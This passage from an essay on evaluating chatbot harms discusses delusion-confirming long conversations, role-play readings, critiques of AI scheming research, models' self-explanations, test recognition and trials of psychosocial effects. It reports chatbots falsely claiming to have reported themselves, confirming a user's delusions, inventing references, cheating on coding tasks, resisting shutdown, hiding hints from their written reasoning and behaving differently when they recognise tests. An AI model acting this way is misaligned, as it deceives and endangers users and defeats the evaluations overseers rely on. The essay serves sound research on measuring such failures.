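Researchers can test part of this account by regenerating a reply. When a chatbot plays 20 questions, it is supposed to think of an object before the user starts guessing. If the user regenerates its final answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits everything it said earlier. That could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

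The same method helps distinguish kinds of falsehood. A chatbot that is making things up gives widely varying answers, while one that learned something false in training repeats the same error. A deceptive character may also repeat itself, but its story should depend on what each listener knows. A dishonest car dealer, for example, would lie about a car's age or its mileage, depending on which one the buyer didn't know. Regenerating the response in which ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported itself would have shown whether the claim was a chance invention or one ChatGPT made consistently.

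Grok 4.1 Fast's behavior fits the role-play reading well. When a user with no conversation history declared love, Grok replied that it had no emotions. Nicholls and colleagues then added plot details to the message, such as a name for the chatbot and discoveries the two had shared, and Grok declared its love in return. In its written reasoning before some of its most harmful replies, Grok noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked whether they were. Nicholls and colleagues tried these message variations informally, so the results do not show how often a few details are enough to change Grok's answer.

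An important limit of this reading is that Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. They say it is unclear how such training affects their account. It evidently matters a great deal, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were given the same thread as GPT-4o and mostly refused to play the role that the thread suggested.

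Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account weakens the case for inferring hidden goals from a chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't make the behavior any less dangerous. They observe that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account would get little consolation from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. One sequence of 16 signs only repeated a request for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

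Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They say this research relies on anecdotes, lacks controls, has vague theories and uses words that assume intentions. These criticisms apply to any argument based on a striking transcript, though their paper is not about delusional conversations.

Experiments on alignment need controls because chance and conflicting instructions, as well as bad goals, can make a model behave imperfectly. Some researchers nonetheless treat any departure from perfect behavior as a sign of bad goals. One experiment on cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, but weak players make unexpected moves too. For experiments in which a model resists being shut down, Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison in which researchers tell a model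 to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts, then wavering between finishing a task and shutting down may also reflect mixed instructions rather than a wish to survive.

A similar control for the card-game thread would keep the facts but reverse the man's hopes. He would want to stay in his job while a friend urged him to resign. A chatbot that simply agrees with its users would praise his caution. If the chatbot being tested still encouraged him to resign, agreeableness could not explain its advice.

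Summerfield and colleagues also answer the objection that a single alarming case is enough when the stakes are catastrophic. They compare such a case to a tennis player calling a good serve out. One wrong call does not show whether the player cheated or made a mistake, however important the match is. But they accept that AI improves much faster than apes do, so researchers may sometimes have good reason to publish early results.

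Another of their arguments applies less well to long conversations. They say a model that can scheme but has no tendency to is less dangerous, because people can direct a compliant model. But in a delusional conversation, compliance is often the problem, because the person directing the model is the one at risk.

### Failure without a motive

Nicholls and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement of delusions is a "preventable alignment failure". They reach it without the fourth premise and accept that all of a model's output may be role-play. They think the riskier models' role came from the conversation, while training had given the safer models a more stable one. Whatever the cause, a model that confirms a sick man's delusions is failing to do what its developers and users want.

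This is a good argument that the failure was misalignment in the behavioral sense. There is also good evidence that it was preventable, at least on this thread, because two of the five models largely avoided it. It is less clear why they did. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that training on general values prepares a model for unfamiliar situations better than training on specific dangers. They note that all five models advised Lee to consult a prescriber before he stopped his medication, a risk that the press had already covered. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training philosophy.

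A single verdict on a whole model also leaves out how mixed its behavior can be, even within one reply. After the full thread, GPT-4o recommended that Lee consult his prescriber, but in the same reply it accepted that his medication dulled his perception of the simulation. "GPT-4o confirms delusions after a long history of confirming them" describes the evidence better than "GPT-4o is misaligned", and it identifies a specific behavior for a developer to fix.

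### Three conversations about a home business

The same standards apply to informal tests by individual users. *Helpfulness vs Epistemic Reliability in LLMs*, a case study on Hugging Face's discussion forum, describes one long conversation each with GPT, Claude and Gemini. The user began each conversation by asking for realistic home-based business ideas, then asked for professional justification, technical details and evidence that would make the business look credible. The user did not try to get around any safety rules.

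Claude challenged unsupported claims throughout and refused to present entertainment technology as scientific evidence. Gemini at first acknowledged that no academic literature supported the proposed method, but later supplied article titles and authors that the user could not verify. GPT built technical plans and contract language on an idea that had started as speculation, though it did not invent sources.

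If the logs, which the author offers on request, match this account, they show that two chatbots behaved in these ways once. Gemini's thread is the most informative because its later answer can be compared with its earlier one. The change between them does not show that length was responsible, since the later messages asked for something different. The change can also be explained without a hidden goal, because the user asked for credibility and Gemini supplied it.

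The author claims no rates, and three conversations are too few to estimate them. A model that drifts in 95% of such conversations would still not drift in a single one 5% of the time. The results also cannot rank the models, because if all three had the same 50% chance of drifting, exactly two would drift in 37.5% of such experiments. The case study does not identify the model versions, and the three conversations were comparable but not identical.

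The author suggests that the models favored consistency with the earlier conversation over checking their assumptions. This is plausible, because outcomes often changed when Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies, but the case study did not test it. A commenter on the forum proposes repeating the runs, varying the wording and asking the same question in a new chat. Regenerating Gemini's references would be another easy check. If the titles changed each time, Gemini was probably making them up.

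The case study is most useful for distinguishing between two failures, inventing sources and building on speculation. Checking references can expose invented sources, but a business plan built on speculation may contain no false citations.

### Asking the model to explain itself

In "Safety Test", one of the test messages sent after the full thread, Nicholls and colleagues told the model that the conversation was a test, described documented cases of delusions associated with AI, and asked it to evaluate its own part in the thread. GPT-4o wrote that it had consistently tried to promote "mental well-being and stability". Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it had missed the signs of a crisis and helped to build the delusion. GPT-5 Instant had in fact written all the replies that the two models described as their own.

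Gemini's confession described the thread accurately, but Gemini could not have remembered why it wrote the replies, because it had not written them. A model that did write the earlier replies is in a similar position, because it too reads the transcript and composes a plausible account. Its account may be somewhat better than an outsider's, since the same parameters produced both the replies and the explanation. But someone who reads only the explanation cannot tell whether it draws on anything beyond the transcript.

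The answers are better evidence of what each model can recognize. Gemini could evidently identify signs of a crisis, although it had gone along with the delusion when answering Lee. Even this is uncertain, because each model answered only once and the message strongly hinted that something had gone wrong. Researchers could send the same message after a harmless conversation to see whether Gemini would admit fault whenever a user suggested it.

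The reasoning that a model writes before its answer has a related weakness. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a hint often made models switch to a particular answer, but the models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. (A later passage in their paper instead gives 20–30% as the share that left it out.) Grok's comments about role-play are therefore a good reason to test whether it mistakes distress for fiction, but they do not prove that it does.

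### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Models do better than chance when asked whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues object that this does not show a model knows when it is itself being tested. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

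For a study of long threads, the practical question is whether recognition changes the replies. Suppose that a model treats a share r of the test threads as tests. If p_T is its rate of harmful replies in those threads and p_U is its rate in the threads it treats as real, the measured rate is

m = r·p_T + (1 − r)·p_U

Suppose the overall rate of harmful replies, m, is 5%, and the share of threads that the model recognizes as tests, r, is 60%. If the model never gives a harmful reply when it recognizes a test, its rate in the other threads is 12.5%. If it gives harmful replies in 8% of the recognized tests, its rate in the others is 0.5%. The second case could occur because a model that takes a thread for a game may play along more freely. Recognition can therefore make a chatbot look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

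In Kissane and colleagues' 2026 study, making coding conversations more realistic did not significantly change how often models cheated, though even the more realistic conversations did not usually pass for real ones.

A more direct experiment would send the same thread with and without a note that it is a test. If the replies changed, that would show that recognizing a test affects how the model responds. If they stayed the same, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might have treated both versions as tests.

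### Why effects on people need trials

All of these experiments examine what chatbots write. Nicholls and colleagues could not tell whether a warm refusal makes a user more willing to accept help or more attached to the chatbot, because their user, Lee, was fictional. Chat logs come from real users, but the logs Moore and colleagues studied came from people selected because they had been harmed.

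The statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to the same logs cannot settle the matter either, because it shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's later ones. When researchers compare people who use chatbots heavily with people who do not, they face a similar problem:

observed difference = effect of the chatbot + difference that would have existed anyway

Random assignment makes the second term zero on average. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. All agreed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

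With daily usage time held constant, people who used either voice ended the study slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. People assigned to personal subjects ended slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could choose any subject. The coefficients for these differences range from 0.03 to 0.11 in size, on scales from 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence. Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

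People who talked for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a lonely month may have turned to the chatbot more often.

Holding daily time constant also weakens the comparisons between the groups. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Comparing people who talk for six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical expressive-voice users, which can bring back the personal differences that random assignment had removed. The starting scores for dependence were also taken after the first week of chatting, so they already include any early effect.

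The study provides little evidence about delusional threads because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the researchers did not vary how readily the chatbot agreed with them. A later trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), came closer by changing the model's behavior directly, steering it to seek or avoid a relationship with the user over 20 daily sessions. The researchers used several steering strengths, so they could examine how people's responses changed with strength as well as with time.

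The comparison group can greatly affect what a trial shows. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over a semester in both the control group and the group that had a well-being app called Flourish, but more steeply in the app group. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole decline. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

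Surveys of existing users are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But among people who kept using their chatbots, how intensely they used them at the first survey did not clearly predict later well-being (coefficient −0.02, interval −0.13 to 0.09). People who had stopped by the second survey may have fared differently.

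Random assignment also has the drawback of removing people's choice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) studied conversations with an AI that averaged about 12 exchanges. It reports that the benefit of the AI's emotional support depended on people choosing it, but that the support shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen it. A trial that assigns everyone a chatbot may therefore misjudge its effect on people who seek one out.

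Researchers can study changes in belief more safely if the belief is harmless. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a rule with a chatbot's help. The researchers varied the feedback to test whether flattering replies made people more confident and less likely to find the rule. The median participant took 5.4 minutes, so the experiment cannot show what weeks of agreement would do.

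Severe harms are too rare for trials of this size to detect reliably. Suppose 0.07% of users would show signs of psychosis or mania with one version of a chatbot and 0.14% with another. Researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They also could not ethically assign vulnerable people to the version they believed was more dangerous. A company could, however, give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare them with users who did not have it yet.
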